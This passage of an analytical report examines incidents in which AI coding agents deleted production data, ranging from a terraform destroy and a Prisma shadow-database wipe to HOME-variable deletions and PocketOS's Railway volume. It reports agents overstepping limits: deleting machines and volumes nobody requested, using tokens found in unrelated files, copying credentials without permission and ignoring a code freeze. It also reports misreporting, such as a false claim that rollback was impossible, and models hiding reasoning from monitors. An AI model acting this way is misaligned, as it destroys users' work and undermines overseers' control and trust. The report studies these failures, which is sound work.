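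Grigorev then asked the agent to find and delete only the duplicates, using the AWS command-line tool. Meanwhile, he archived the Terraform folder on his old laptop, moved the archive to the new one and pointed the agent to it for comparison. The agent unpacked the archive into the working folder, which replaced the current state file with the one that listed the production resources. When it had trouble deleting some duplicates individually, it proposed `terraform destroy`, saying that Terraform had created them and could remove them more cleanly. Grigorev thought this was logical and let the agent run the command.

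The command deleted the course platform's database, network, servers and load balancers. The database held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries, including one table with 1,943,200 rows. AWS restored it a day later from a snapshot that Grigorev couldn't see in his own account.

The agent argued for `terraform destroy` on the grounds that Terraform had created the duplicates. That was true, but Terraform had also created production, so it was no reason to think the command would spare production. Before the agent unpacked the archive, the same command would have deleted only duplicates. Restoring a missing state file is normally the right repair, but it was dangerous here because an unfinished clean-up still relied on the previous state file.

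Nobody asked the agent beforehand what it expected to lose. It may have believed that the state file still listed the duplicates, or it may not have considered the file at all. Grigorev didn't know that the file had changed either. Fortune (2026) traces the loss to a small setup mistake on the new laptop, but this explains only the missing file and the resulting duplicates, not the deletion that the restored file led to.

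The evidence is one user's report, though it is unusually careful and includes a timeline and an admission of fault. His two accounts agree on the sequence of events but differ on the agent's words. In his post, the agent says it cannot continue and will use `terraform destroy`, but in the interview it calls deleting resources one by one boring. Only the interview mentions an explicit order not to touch production.

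The read-only command `terraform plan -destroy` would have exposed the error by listing everything that `terraform destroy` was about to delete, including the course database. `terraform destroy` normally prints the same list and waits for the user to type "yes". In his timeline, Grigorev mentions an auto-approve command, which skips that confirmation.

### Three virtual machines that the agent couldn't find

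An empty state file can lead an agent to conclude that existing resources are absent. Any search that covers only part of a system can cause the same mistake. Many cloud systems divide resources into namespaces, and a name has meaning only within its own namespace. Looking up a machine in the wrong namespace returns nothing, even if the machine is running in another.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report on that family of models, describes such a case from the company's internal use. A user authorised GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model, to delete three virtual machines, numbered 1, 2 and 3 in the report. The agent couldn't find those names in one namespace, so it chose machines 5, 6 and 7 instead without asking. It killed their active processes and forcibly removed worktrees, the folders where programmers edit a git project. It later acknowledged that uncommitted work on machine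 6 might be gone, and stopped when the user objected.

Two separate errors are possible here, and a better model of where things are would correct only one of them.

The first is concluding that something doesn't exist because a search of one place didn't find it. How much a failed search proves depends on how much it covered, and the calculation is the same as for a clean check of the two photo folders. Suppose there is a 98% chance that a machine exists, because a colleague has just named it, and the search covers one of two equally likely namespaces. The chance that the machine exists and the search misses it is 0.49, and the chance that it doesn't exist is 0.02, so after an empty search the probability that it exists is still 0.49/0.51, or 96%. Even if the search would find an existing machine 99% of the time, an empty result leaves a 33% chance that the machine exists. In Grigorev's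 case, production almost certainly existed because the course website was running, so an empty state file should not have been treated as evidence that it didn't.

The agent's second error was to substitute other machines. Even if machines 1 to 3 had been gone, the user had not given permission to delete any others, and the agent should have reported that there was nothing to delete. The faulty inference alone would have led to a false report and left three machines running up a bill. The substitution put somebody's work at risk, and an agent could make that error even if it modelled every namespace correctly.

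The agent may also have thought that machines 5, 6 and 7 were the ones the user meant, under different names. That would be a false belief about names, but in acting on it the agent would still have been guessing what the user wanted destroyed.

The published evidence can't settle this. It is OpenAI's own statement, a short summary by the company's automated misbehaviour monitor, and it leaves out the commands and the agent's reasoning. OpenAI presents the case as an example of overreach.

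The agent would have discovered its faulty inference if it had searched for the three names in every namespace its credentials could reach. An empty result would still not prove that the machines were gone, since they could be somewhere those credentials didn't reach. No read-only check can authorize a substitution, but listing the running processes on machine 6 would have shown that somebody was using it.

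### A production database used as a test database

A connection string can identify the right database but be in the wrong place in a command. In July 2026, a developer gave Claude Opus 5 direct access to a database on Supabase, a PostgreSQL hosting service, and asked for help with a website's comparison pages. The agent was allowed to run commands and fix problems with the database's structure. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, cites the developer's Reddit post as saying that the agent destroyed the data within ten minutes.

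The agent was using Prisma, which manages a database's tables through a series of stored changes called migrations. The command `prisma migrate diff` compares two versions of the table structure. To find the structure a folder of migrations would produce, Prisma replays them in a disposable "shadow" database, which it clears first. The agent gave the production database's address as the shadow database, using the option `--shadow-database-url`.

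Prisma cleared production and rebuilt it from an outdated migrations folder. All 22 tables lost their contents, including users, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools. Two tables, for blog posts and access keys, disappeared because the old migrations had never included them. The agent then stopped, told the developer that the database was destroyed, and took the blame. The developer recovered most of the data, which belonged to a personal project, from backups and other sources.

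According to Antipov, the agent mistook production for a temporary environment. The agent may instead have known that the address belonged to production but thought that a command with "diff" in its name only reads data. That would be an error about what the command does, not about which database the address opens. One user's report, retold by a journalist, isn't enough to tell which error the agent made.

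If the agent had the first belief, counting the rows in the users table at that address would have exposed the error, because a disposable database shouldn't contain real users. The database's name might not have helped, since Supabase databases are normally called `postgres`. If the agent had the second belief, it would have learned nothing new from the count and needed to read the documentation for the option instead.

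Prisma's advice on stopping agents from dropping databases summarizes a user's bug report in which a request to change a single field ended with 87 dropped tables. The project's `.env` file, which stores settings such as database addresses, pointed to production, and the tool didn't check for this. When a warning blocks such a command, the error message also gives the option that overrides the block, and agents tend to use it. Printing the host name from the `.env` file, without the password, would have shown that the command was going to production, provided the agent knew which host was production.

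The other comes from Bruno Lemos, a developer in Brazil. Ticong (2026), in *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*, describes a screenshot in which the model admits that it "mistakenly ran destructive integration tests" and cleared a production database's tables. Integration tests check a program together with its database, and many empty the tables first so that every run starts the same way. Even correct test code can destroy production data if its connection string points to the production database. Lemos's report, which rests on that screenshot, doesn't explain how the tests became connected to production. Checking the host and row counts of the database at the address in the test settings would have revealed the connection.

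### Temporary folders and the HOME variable

Agents create many temporary folders and delete them afterwards, so mistaking another folder for a temporary one can do serious damage. In July 2026, several users of OpenAI's Codex reported that GPT-5.6 had deleted their files. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, explained the most common cause in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces. The model tries to point the environment variable `HOME` to a temporary folder, then deletes the real home folder by mistake. This happens mostly when users give the agent full access to the computer, without a sandbox or an automatic review of risky commands.

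On Macs and Linux machines, the `HOME` environment variable contains the path of the user's home folder, where many programs look for their settings. An agent can sensibly change `HOME` temporarily to test a program without touching the user's real settings, but the change may end sooner than the agent expects.

Sottiaux's statement doesn't include the commands, but an invented example shows how the error can occur. An agent runs `HOME=/tmp/trial ./run-tests`, which changes the variable for that command only. It then runs `rm -rf "$HOME"` to clean up, but `HOME` is back to `/Users/ana`, so the command deletes Ana's home directory. Running `HOME=/tmp/trial rm -rf "$HOME"` deletes the same directory, because the shell fills in `$HOME` before it applies the new value. With `export`, the new value lasts for the rest of the shell session, but some harnesses start a new shell for every tool call,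 which resets it.

An agent in this position knows that the home folder matters, since it set up the temporary folder to protect it. It is wrong only about the value of `$HOME` at the time of the deletion. Running `ls -d "$HOME"` in the same shell just beforehand would print `/Users/ana` and expose the error.

The explanation comes from a company statement about "a handful of reports" and includes no logs. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'*, Sottiaux added that such incidents happen "extremely rarely" and promised a post-mortem. Two second-hand summaries describe later fixes. Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models* lists several, including an instruction not to reuse system variables for temporary folders, stronger checks on risky deletions and further safety training. Renascence's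 *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026) reports that Codex now verifies the target of every deletion.

Sottiaux didn't name the users, so the explanation may not cover every complaint from that week. Matt Shumer, an investor, lost almost all the files on his Mac to an `rm -rf` command in full-access mode, as his screenshot showed. Joey Kudish, a developer, gave a different cause. Ticong reports that his agent finished its task, began a clean-up he hadn't requested, and gave a subagent (a second agent that does part of the work) an incorrect or incomplete path. The subagent then started deleting files in his home folder. Kudish recovered from backups. A relative path could have caused this if the two agents had different working directories. Printing the absolute path and listing the folder first could have shown the subagent that it wasn't a temporary folder.

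The same problem occurs with other variables and other agents. In *Possible stale Cursor sandbox state after CLI exit contributed to deletion*, a user of the coding tool Cursor reports losing a real workspace. The user suspected settings left over from Cursor's sandbox, but a forum reply attributes the loss to another program, which ran `rm -rf "$TMPDIR"`. `TMPDIR` normally contains the path of a temporary folder. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* attributes the loss to a "variable collision". Each case rests on one user's account, and printing the variable's value just before the deletion would have exposed either error.

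An older case looks similar but involved no variable. In December 2025, Claude Code deleted most of a user's Mac with the command `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`, which Willison (2025) quotes from Claude's reading of the log. On a Mac, `~/` is the standard abbreviation for the home folder, and the agent included it among the things to delete. Anyone who read the command could have spotted the problem, or the agent could have run `ls -d` on the same four paths. With `rm -rf "$HOME"`, reading the command isn't enough, because the result depends on a value that the command doesn't show.

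### The cache-clearing command under Windows Subsystem for Linux

A variable can also be empty. On 19 July 2026, Udaya Kumar P L, who directs a project at the Mythic Society in Bengaluru to photograph and scan old stone inscriptions, asked Claude Code to clear a web application's cache. The application ran in Windows Subsystem for Linux 2 (WSL2), which runs a Linux system inside Windows and shows the Windows drives as the folders `/mnt/c` and `/mnt/d`.

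The CyberSec Guru's *Anatomy of a Catastrophe* reproduces the command. Its first part correctly searched the application's temporary folder for directories with "ache" in their names. For each one, it started a second shell to empty the directory, with this instruction:

`sh -c "rm -rf \"$1\"/*"`

Here `$1` was supposed to stand for the directory the search had found. But because the instruction was in double quotes, the first shell filled in `$1` before the second one started. In the first shell `$1` had no value, so the second shell received `rm -rf ""/*`, which is the same as `rm -rf /*`. This command deletes everything it can in the file system, including the contents of the Windows drives. Single quotes would have left `$1` for the second shell to fill in.

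The deletion ran for about four minutes. The agent noticed and tried twice to stop it, but its own safety system blocked both attempts, and Udaya shut down WSL by hand. The society lost about 15% of its archive, including the only photographs of some sites.

The command also sent its error messages to `/dev/null`, which discards them. A deletion across a whole system under an ordinary account would normally produce a stream of "permission denied" messages, which might have revealed the mistake within seconds. Deleting files doesn't confer administrator rights, though The CyberSec Guru suggests that the deletion gained them along the way. The command didn't need them to reach the Windows files, because WSL by default lets every Linux user write to whatever the Windows user can.

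The evidence is one user's GitHub report, retold on a blog. But the command is good evidence for the mechanism, because anyone can work out how a shell would interpret it.

A suitable check is to run the same line with `echo` in place of `rm -rf` and the quotation marks unchanged. It would have printed `/bin`, `/etc`, `/mnt` and the other top-level folders. Running only the search is a more obvious check, but it would have listed the right cache directories and made the command look safe, because the error came later, when the shell filled in `$1`.

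This is a different incident from the widely reported loss of 48,000 files, which happened through Windows junctions, the mechanism discussed earlier. The two are easy to confuse because Claude Code was the agent in both and both happened on Windows.

| | Mythic Society | Loss of 48,218 files |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 19 July 2026 | September 2026 |
| Where the command ran | Linux inside Windows | Windows |
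| Task | Clear a cache | Rebuild a test copy of a project |
| Why the deletion reached live data | An empty variable turned a cache path into `/*` | 614 junctions in the test copy led to the live project |
| Duration | About 4 minutes | 103 seconds |

Antipov (2026), in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*, mentions WSL2 in connection with the September loss only because Claude Code's built-in sandbox doesn't work on Windows without it. The developer had asked the agent to update a "mirror", a copy of the project for testing fixes. An existing script couldn't do this, so the agent wrote its own to remove the old copy. The agent's script deleted 55,550 files, according to its log. Of these, 7,332 belonged to the old mirror and, by the developer's calculation, 48,218 belonged to the live project.

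*«Я щось зламав»* (InternetUA, 2026) adds that this was the last of eleven tasks and that the first ten had gone well. The developer had told the agent to leave the original files alone, but the agent broke that rule by using paths that appeared to be inside the copy. Git could still list thousands of file names afterwards, but the files' contents were gone.

The log count makes this evidence somewhat better than a complaint alone, but Antipov notes that nobody has independently confirmed the loss, and TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports that the developer's Reddit post is no longer online. On Windows, `dir /AL /S` lists the junctions and other links below a folder. Running it on the mirror before the deletion would have shown all 614.

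Some of these reports lack the detail needed for a diagnosis. In *Cursor wiped ~300GB from my system after a simple cache cleanup request*, a user describes losing years of work, and a reply asks for the exact terminal commands. Without them, we can't tell whether a variable, a link or a badly chosen path caused the loss, or which check would have caught it.

### Checking what a name refers to

For most kinds of name, a short read-only command shows what it refers to. Each leaves something open.

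| Name | Read-only check | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| A path on Linux | `realpath` followed by the path | Whether a drive attached at two places makes two paths lead to the same files |
| A variable in a command | The same command with `echo` in place of the deleting program | Whether the folder it prints contains anything important |
| A PostgreSQL connection string | `\conninfo` in the client `psql` | Whether that host is production |
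| AWS credentials | `aws sts get-caller-identity` | Which environment within the account |
| A Terraform folder | `terraform state list` | Resources that the state file doesn't include |

The check for AWS credentials prints the account they belong to, which is enough to identify production if it has its own account. Grigorev kept development and production in one account and one state file, as he explains in the Rootly interview, so the check would have printed the same account for both. A token can also grant more access than the task needs, as one did when the software company PocketOS lost a storage volume.

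An agent may change credentials partway through a task. In another of OpenAI's published summaries, GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't read some cloud files from a remote machine. It found cached access tokens on the local machine, copied them to the remote one without permission and restarted the job. OpenAI doesn't report any damage to the wrong data. But after a change of credentials, the job may be running under a different identity, and what the agent learned earlier about which data it can reach and change may no longer be true.

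The result of a check can go out of date. If Grigorev's agent had run `terraform state list` before it unpacked the archive, it would have seen only the duplicates, and `terraform destroy` would have looked safe. An agent has to run the check after the last step that could change what the name refers to, and in the same shell, folder and account as the command that depends on it.

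## Whether a backup survives the deletion

When an agent deletes the wrong store, the size of the loss depends on which copies remain. If last night's backup is with another provider, the owner loses a day's changes. If it was on the disk that the agent deleted, the owner may lose everything. A backup protects data only against faults outside its failure domain, so before running a risky command, an agent has to know whether the command could also damage the backup.

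### Two stores or one volume

Suppose a company keeps a copy of its data in each of two stores, and each store has a 1% chance of failing in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail in the same year is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 0.01%. If both stores are on one volume (a virtual disk that a hosting company provides) and fail only when the volume does, the chance is 1%. Extra copies on the same volume don't protect against losing that volume.

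Many real arrangements are somewhere in between. Suppose each store still has a 1% chance of failing, but a tenth of that risk comes from a shared cause, such as a command that can delete both. Let *c* be the 0.1% chance of the shared cause, and *i* the chance that a store fails by itself when the shared cause doesn't occur. Then *c* + (1 − *c*)*i* = 1%, so *i* is about 0.9%, and

P(both fail) = *c* + (1 − *c*)*i*² ≈ 0.1% + 0.008% ≈ 0.11%

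This risk is eleven times the risk for independent stores, and more than nine-tenths of it comes from the shared cause. Putting one copy where the command can't reach it would remove most of the risk, while better disks would barely reduce it.

Quick repairs help only with independent failures. If each of two copies has a 1% chance of failing in a year and the owner replaces a failed copy within a day, independent failures destroy the data only when the other copy fails during that day. The chance is about 2 × 0.01 × 0.01/365 a year, or one in 1.8 million. A command that deletes both copies at once leaves no time for a repair.

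With agents, the shared cause of failure is often a credential. Two copies in different buildings are in the same failure domain if one access token can delete both. An account can also be a failure domain. In May 2026, Google suspended several cloud accounts, including one belonging to the hosting company Railway. Backlist's *Railway outage postmortem* (2026) reproduces a post in which Railway's chief executive wrote that the company's network control system went offline even though it ran in several data-centre zones. This was an outage rather than a loss of data, but running in several zones had not protected the system against losing the account.

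The name of a backup feature doesn't show where the backup is. Google Cloud's *About backups* describes "volume backups" as copies stored independently of the volume, which customers can restore even after deleting the volume. Railway also offers volume backups, but Railway's *Backups* includes the caveat "Wiping a volume deletes all backups." An agent that assumed both products worked the same way would be wrong about one of them.

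### How PocketOS lost its production volume

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings, payments and vehicle records, and it kept its database at Railway. The fullest account of the company's data loss is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by its founder, Jer Crane. On 24 April 2026, Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, hit a credential mismatch during a routine task in the staging environment. It tried to fix this by deleting a Railway volume, though nobody had asked it to delete anything.

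The agent needed a token to delete a volume and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane's company had created the token to add and remove web domains, and he writes that he didn't know it could also delete volumes. The agent sent Railway a single `volumeDelete` request with a volume's ID. Railway deleted the volume, which held the production database, without asking for confirmation. According to Crane, this took nine seconds.

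The volume-level backups disappeared too. The newest backup Crane could restore was three months old, so when people arrived to collect cars on Saturday morning, his customers had no record of them. He spent the day helping his customers reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

In its later explanation, the agent quoted two of its safety rules, one against guessing and another against running "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user explicitly asks. Crane says these match Cursor's published system prompt and his own project rules. Deleting a volume isn't a git command, so the second rule didn't literally cover it, though its purpose was clear enough. Crane doesn't mention the agent having any information about where the backups were or what the token could do.

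### The agent's written explanation

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, and he treats its answer as a confession. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would be "scoped to staging only", and that it hadn't checked whether the volume's ID was shared across environments or read Railway's documentation.

This explanation came after the loss, so it is weak evidence of what the agent believed beforehand. The agent may have mistaken the production volume for a staging one, or it may not have considered the environment at all. Its reasoning from before the request might help show which, but Crane didn't publish it.

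The explanation doesn't mention backups, so there is no evidence that the agent expected one to survive or considered the matter. The customer seems to have had the clearest mistaken belief about the backups, since Crane complains that Railway had "buried" the caveat in its documentation.

A correct model of where the data lived might not have prevented the loss either. Even if the volume had belonged to staging, the agent would still have deleted something nobody had asked it to delete, using a token meant for another job. Checking the volume's service and environment could have exposed a mistake about the target, but the agent would have had to ask Crane to find out whether he wanted anything deleted.

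### What Railway recovered and changed

On Sunday, Crane posted that he had his data back. 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (2026) quotes him saying that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, "got our data restored within 30 minutes" of finding out. Cooper confirmed the timing and blamed a "rogue customer AI" that had a fully permissioned token, and an old endpoint that lacked Railway's delayed deletion.

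In Railway's longer reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab confirms Crane's account of the token and the request. But Crane wrote that Railway had no way to limit a token's permissions, and Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed, though the process for creating one didn't make it obvious which to choose. Crane also believed the deletion had destroyed every recent backup. Abdelwahab says it only made the backups "look unavailable" in Railway's dashboard, and that Railway also keeps offsite disaster backups for every customer, including those who haven't set up any backups themselves.

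Neither Cooper nor Abdelwahab says which copy Railway restored. It may have been a volume backup whose database entry had disappeared, in which case Crane was wrong about what the request had destroyed. It may also have been an offsite disaster backup, which would fit his account and Railway's documented caveat but would mean that a recent copy existed that he had no way to see.

Railway changed its API (the interface through which programs send it commands) so that deletions can be undone for 48 hours, as they already could be in the dashboard. It also delayed the deletion of backups and promised to make the choice of token clearer. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reports that neither Cursor nor Anthropic had made a comparable statement when the data was restored.

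Customers had run into both weaknesses before. In the forum thread *Is there a way to protect PG backups (from volume wipe)* (tlonny), a customer who often wiped test volumes worried about accidentally wiping production and losing the backups with it. Another user suggested an offsite copy. Eleven days before the PocketOS loss, a customer found two volumes attached at the same path and deleted the wrong one with the same API request (antjanlaban, 2026, *Postgress volume lost*). A Railway employee answered that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour window covered only the dashboard.

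The post doesn't mention an agent, so this may have been human error. People can evidently pick the wrong volume too, although Abdelwahab writes that they know production from staging while agents often have a wrong model of the difference. If Railway was already keeping disaster backups for everyone, a copy of this customer's database may have existed when the employee called the loss permanent. The thread doesn't show whether anyone looked for one.

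### What Railway's backups protect against now

In May 2026, muckenhammer-create (2026) asked for help in *Production Data Loss* after replacing a production volume. According to the reply, a deleted volume can be restored within the new 48-hour grace period, but there was apparently no such window for a volume whose contents had been wiped. An agent that had learned only that "deletions on Railway can be undone" could still lose all the data on a volume by wiping it.

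A later guide, Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres*, describes three kinds of copy and when each is useful.

| Copy | Where it is | After a bad change to some rows | After someone deletes the volume or project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume backup | With the volume | Restores the last snapshot | Gone |
| Archive of the database's log | A storage bucket | Restores any moment in about the last four weeks | Not to be relied on |
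| Dump made with `pg_dump` | Wherever the customer puts it | Restores the last dump | Survives if it is offsite |

The log archive isn't on the volume, so it might survive if only the volume is deleted, but the guide lists offsite dumps as the only copies that survive either deletion. The guide's worked example is less safe than this suggests, because the customer creates the storage bucket for the dumps inside the same project. The guide also offers the alternative of a bucket with another provider, which would clearly be outside that failure domain.

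Documentation doesn't always settle what a command will destroy. According to this guide, restoring an old volume backup removes any newer ones. According to Railway's *Backups*, the newer ones stay on the previous volume, which Railway keeps. An agent that finds both pages has reason to copy the newer backups elsewhere before restoring an old one, but an agent that finds only *Backups* might not do so. Asking may not help either. When char-perc asked in *Backup security / reliability* where Railway stores its volume backups, the pinned answer was that the internal infrastructure "will not be discussed publicly".

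### Replit's agent and the rollback

An agent on the coding platform Replit made the opposite error in July 2025. Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was testing whether he could build an app by chatting with the agent. Fortune (2025) reports that it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, and the agent had explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval.

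Lemkin then asked about getting the data back. In posts that LatestLY quotes, he says the agent told him that Replit's rollback feature didn't support databases and that it had destroyed all the database's versions. He ran the rollback anyway, and it worked.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. In a post reproduced by NDTV, he confirmed that an agent working in development had deleted production data, and he promised a refund and a postmortem. The Stack quotes him as saying that Replit had backups and "a one-click restore for your entire project state". Fortune and an interview with Masad, quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, agree that the data was recovered, but Fortune credits Lemkin with the recovery and the interview credits Replit.

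Lemkin called the agent's claim a lie, but Fortune reports that he also offered another explanation, that the agent didn't know what recovery options existed. To lie, the agent would have had to believe that the rollback would work, and the reports contain no evidence from before the claim that it did. On an ordinary PostgreSQL server with no backup, a deleted table is lost, so an agent relying on general knowledge could easily have mistakenly assumed the same of Replit.

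The Stack faults Lemkin for not reading the manual, which listed "any database changes" among the things a rollback reverses. However, the same passage says the rollback affects the whole development environment and doesn't mention production. The rollback did cover production, because Replit hadn't yet separated the development and production databases, but a careful reader could have been unsure of that.

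Testing a rollback discards every change made after the chosen checkpoint, so an agent should save a copy of the current state first. The point-in-time restore in Railway's guide avoids this loss by creating a new database beside the old one, and the owner can inspect the new database before switching to it.

Replit's *Data recovery* now lists separate recovery methods, with checkpoint rollback for the development database and point-in-time restore for production. Replit then announced optional daily backups of production databases on 4 September 2026. An agent that now says a checkpoint rollback won't restore production may well be right, but it would be wrong to say that recovery is impossible.

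### Losses later in 2026

A loss reported in October 2026 looked like a case of an agent destroying work that had no backup. Gil (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show*, cites unnamed sources in the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet. They alleged that a production company gave an AI agent access to its server, and that the agent erased the finished edit of the second season of *The Challenge Sverige* weeks before the premiere. Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026), citing the same newspaper, put the loss at hundreds of days of work.

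The AI agent blamed for the deletion probably didn't exist. Priestley (2026), in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*, reports that the broadcaster, TV4, investigated and found human error, with no AI involved. TV4 has an interest in how the story is told, but its programme director spoke on the record, while the sources for the AI claim were anonymous.

The case is still useful as an example of a failed backup. The raw footage survived, so the producers could cut the season again, but the premiere moved to 2027. An unusable backup has much the same effect as one that shares a volume with the data. In the earlier arithmetic, suppose the stores are independent but the backup has a 10% chance of being unusable. The yearly chance of losing the data is then 0.01 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01), or about 0.11%, the same as when a tenth of the risk was shared. Railway's guide therefore recommends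 restoring a dump into a scratch database on a schedule and recording how long the restore took and how old the dump was.

A developer lost 48,218 files in September 2026 when Claude Code followed Windows junctions into a live project. SC Media UK reports that the deletion also damaged the project's git repository so badly that the file history was unrecoverable, and that commenters on Reddit criticised the lack of a remote backup. The history was a recovery copy that could have undone a bad edit, but the deletion reached the folder where git stored it. Pushing the commits to a server beforehand would have put a copy outside the script's reach.

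### What each error costs

An agent that wrongly believes a backup exists will underestimate the loss *L* in the rule for when to check, and may skip a check it should have made. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a deletion is wrong, that checking takes 5 minutes, and that rebuilding the data would take 400 hours. If the agent thinks it could restore a backup in an hour, the expected loss appears to be 0.02 × 60 = 1.2 minutes, which is less than the time needed to check. Because there is no backup, the expected loss is actually 0.02 × 24,000 = 480 minutes.

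An agent that wrongly says no backup exists causes harm after the deletion by discouraging the user from looking for one. Looking is worthwhile when the chance that a usable copy exists, multiplied by the value of recovering it, exceeds the effort of looking. If recovery would save 200 hours of work and looking takes one hour, looking is worthwhile whenever that chance is above 0.5%. A user who believes an agent's statement that recovery is impossible treats the chance as zero and stops looking.

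Stopping also risks letting the recovery period run out, as could have happened with Baude's lecture notes. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane was still waiting to hear whether recovery was possible. By then, over 60% of Railway's current 48-hour limit would have passed. A user who thinks the data is lost may also wipe the damaged volume to start again, destroying the last copy.

Rebuilding creates its own problems. PocketOS restored the three-month-old backup, so its newest customers were missing from the database but still being billed through the payment system. Crane expected the reconciliation to take weeks. When the full database returned, it would have lacked whatever customers had entered in the meantime, so the two versions would have needed merging.

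PocketOS's data may have come back from a copy that Crane couldn't see. This had happened two months earlier at DataTalks.Club, where `terraform destroy` deleted the database and its visible snapshots, but the data came back from another snapshot that AWS still had. An agent using a customer's credentials can't delete a copy that those credentials can't reach, but it can't find that copy afterwards either. It can truthfully report only that it found no copy with the access it had, and that the provider may have one.

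## How much harm comes from false beliefs about location

When an agent deletes a production database, people tend to conclude that it didn't know which database it was deleting, and that an agent with a better location model would have left the data alone. This conclusion depends on three claims:

1. When the agent acted, it had a false belief about where the data was, what a name referred to or which copies would survive.
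2. With a true belief, it would have acted differently and the data would have survived.
3. This is true of enough losses that better location models would prevent a substantial share of them.

One well-documented incident can support the first two claims, but the third needs a rate. Let *f* be the share of agent-caused losses in which the agent had a false belief about location. Let *c* be the share of those that a true belief would have prevented, and *a* the share of the preventable ones in which the agent could have learned the truth before acting. Sometimes it couldn't, as when two photo folders look identical from where the agent is working. Better location models would prevent *f* × *c* × *a* of all losses. If each share is 60%, the product is about 22%. No published study appears to have measured any of the three.

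### Evidence that the agent held a false belief

Most of the evidence for false beliefs comes from explanations that agents wrote after the loss. A few incidents have stronger evidence, from before or during the agent's action. Ash wrote before its reset that it would delete all the emails. Claude Code tried twice to stop the command that was erasing the Mythic Society's files, which suggests that it had not meant to erase them.

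In other cases, the agent may have had no belief about the matter. The first claim would then be false as stated, but the conclusion would barely change. An agent that never considered whether a folder was the only copy might also have stopped if it had known it was, so such losses belong in *f* too.

An agent that has the right belief about where data lives but doesn't use it is a harder case for the argument that false beliefs cause the harm. Teaching it more about the topology wouldn't help. It would need a reminder of the data's location just as it writes the command.

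A record of the agent's reasoning before the command could often distinguish these cases, but published accounts seldom include one. In tests of whether coding agents destroy a user's changes, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol described planned deletions more explicitly than GPT-5.5, which gave a monitor that read only the reasoning stronger evidence of destructive behaviour. Newer models may reveal less, since OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, which followed Sol, is less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning.

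### Would a true belief have prevented the loss?

To test the second claim, we compare each run with an imagined one in which the agent has the relevant fact about location in mind just before the command. The task, the permissions, the interface and the agent's readiness to exceed its instructions stay the same. In the table, a case is clear if the agent would very probably have stopped. It is mixed if another fault would have remained or a different mistake explains the evidence equally well. It is doubtful if the loss could easily have happened anyway or the account has too little detail to judge.

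| Incident | Effect of a true belief | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Mythic Society archive | The agent wanted to empty a cache and tried to stop the wider deletion | Clear |
| 48,218 files lost through Windows junctions | The agent would have known that its paths led to the originals it had orders to leave alone | Clear |
| Davidov's family photos | The agent would have known that the folder wasn't empty | Clear |
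| Home folders deleted by Codex | The agent would have seen that `HOME` no longer pointed to a temporary folder | Clear, if OpenAI's explanation is right |
| DataTalks.Club | The agent would have known that the state file listed production, when its task was to delete duplicates | Clear |
| PocketOS | Production would probably have survived, but the agent might still have deleted a staging volume without a request | Mixed |
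| Ash's email | The agent would have known the reset was useless, but a stranger could still have pressed it to do other damage | Mixed |
| Supabase database cleared through Prisma | It would have helped if the agent mistook the address, but not if it misunderstood the command | Mixed |
| Sol's virtual machines | It would have helped only if machines 1 to 3 existed in another namespace | Doubtful |
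| Replit | The agent had orders not to proceed without approval, whichever database it was changing | Doubtful |
| 300 GB lost in a Cursor cache clean-up | The account doesn't include the commands | Doubtful |

Five of the eleven incidents are clear, but that proportion can't be used as an estimate of *c* because the list includes only incidents where the location of data plausibly mattered. It leaves out the many ways an agent can lose work without any confusion about copies, such as writing a faulty program that corrupts the records it processes. The verdicts also depend on accounts by users and companies that nobody else has checked.

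A false belief can clearly cause a loss and still be only one of several causes. At DataTalks.Club, separate cloud accounts for production and development would also have saved the database, and so would a careful reading of the list of resources to delete. Each cause was necessary, so removing any one would have prevented the loss. The shares of losses that different remedies could prevent can therefore add up to more than 100%. If narrower permissions would have prevented eight losses out of ten and true beliefs seven, then at least five of the ten could have been prevented by either remedy alone.

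### Permissions, interfaces and overeagerness

The case for blaming excessive permissions is strong, because an agent can't delete data that its credentials don't let it change, whatever it believes. Limiting access protects against location errors, misunderstood commands, overreach and attackers who take control of the agent. The owner can also test the limit by trying a forbidden command, but testing what an agent believes is much harder. Several of the incidents involved wide access, including the PocketOS deletion and most of the Codex ones.

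However, some tasks need the dangerous permission. Grigorev wanted the agent to delete duplicates that were in the same account as production. Setting narrow permissions also requires someone to have a correct model of where data lives. Crane didn't know what his token could reach, so he made the error about access before the agent did.

There is a similar case for blaming interfaces. If Railway's API had already had the dashboard's 48-hour undo period, PocketOS might have recovered from the agent's mistake in minutes instead of over a weekend.

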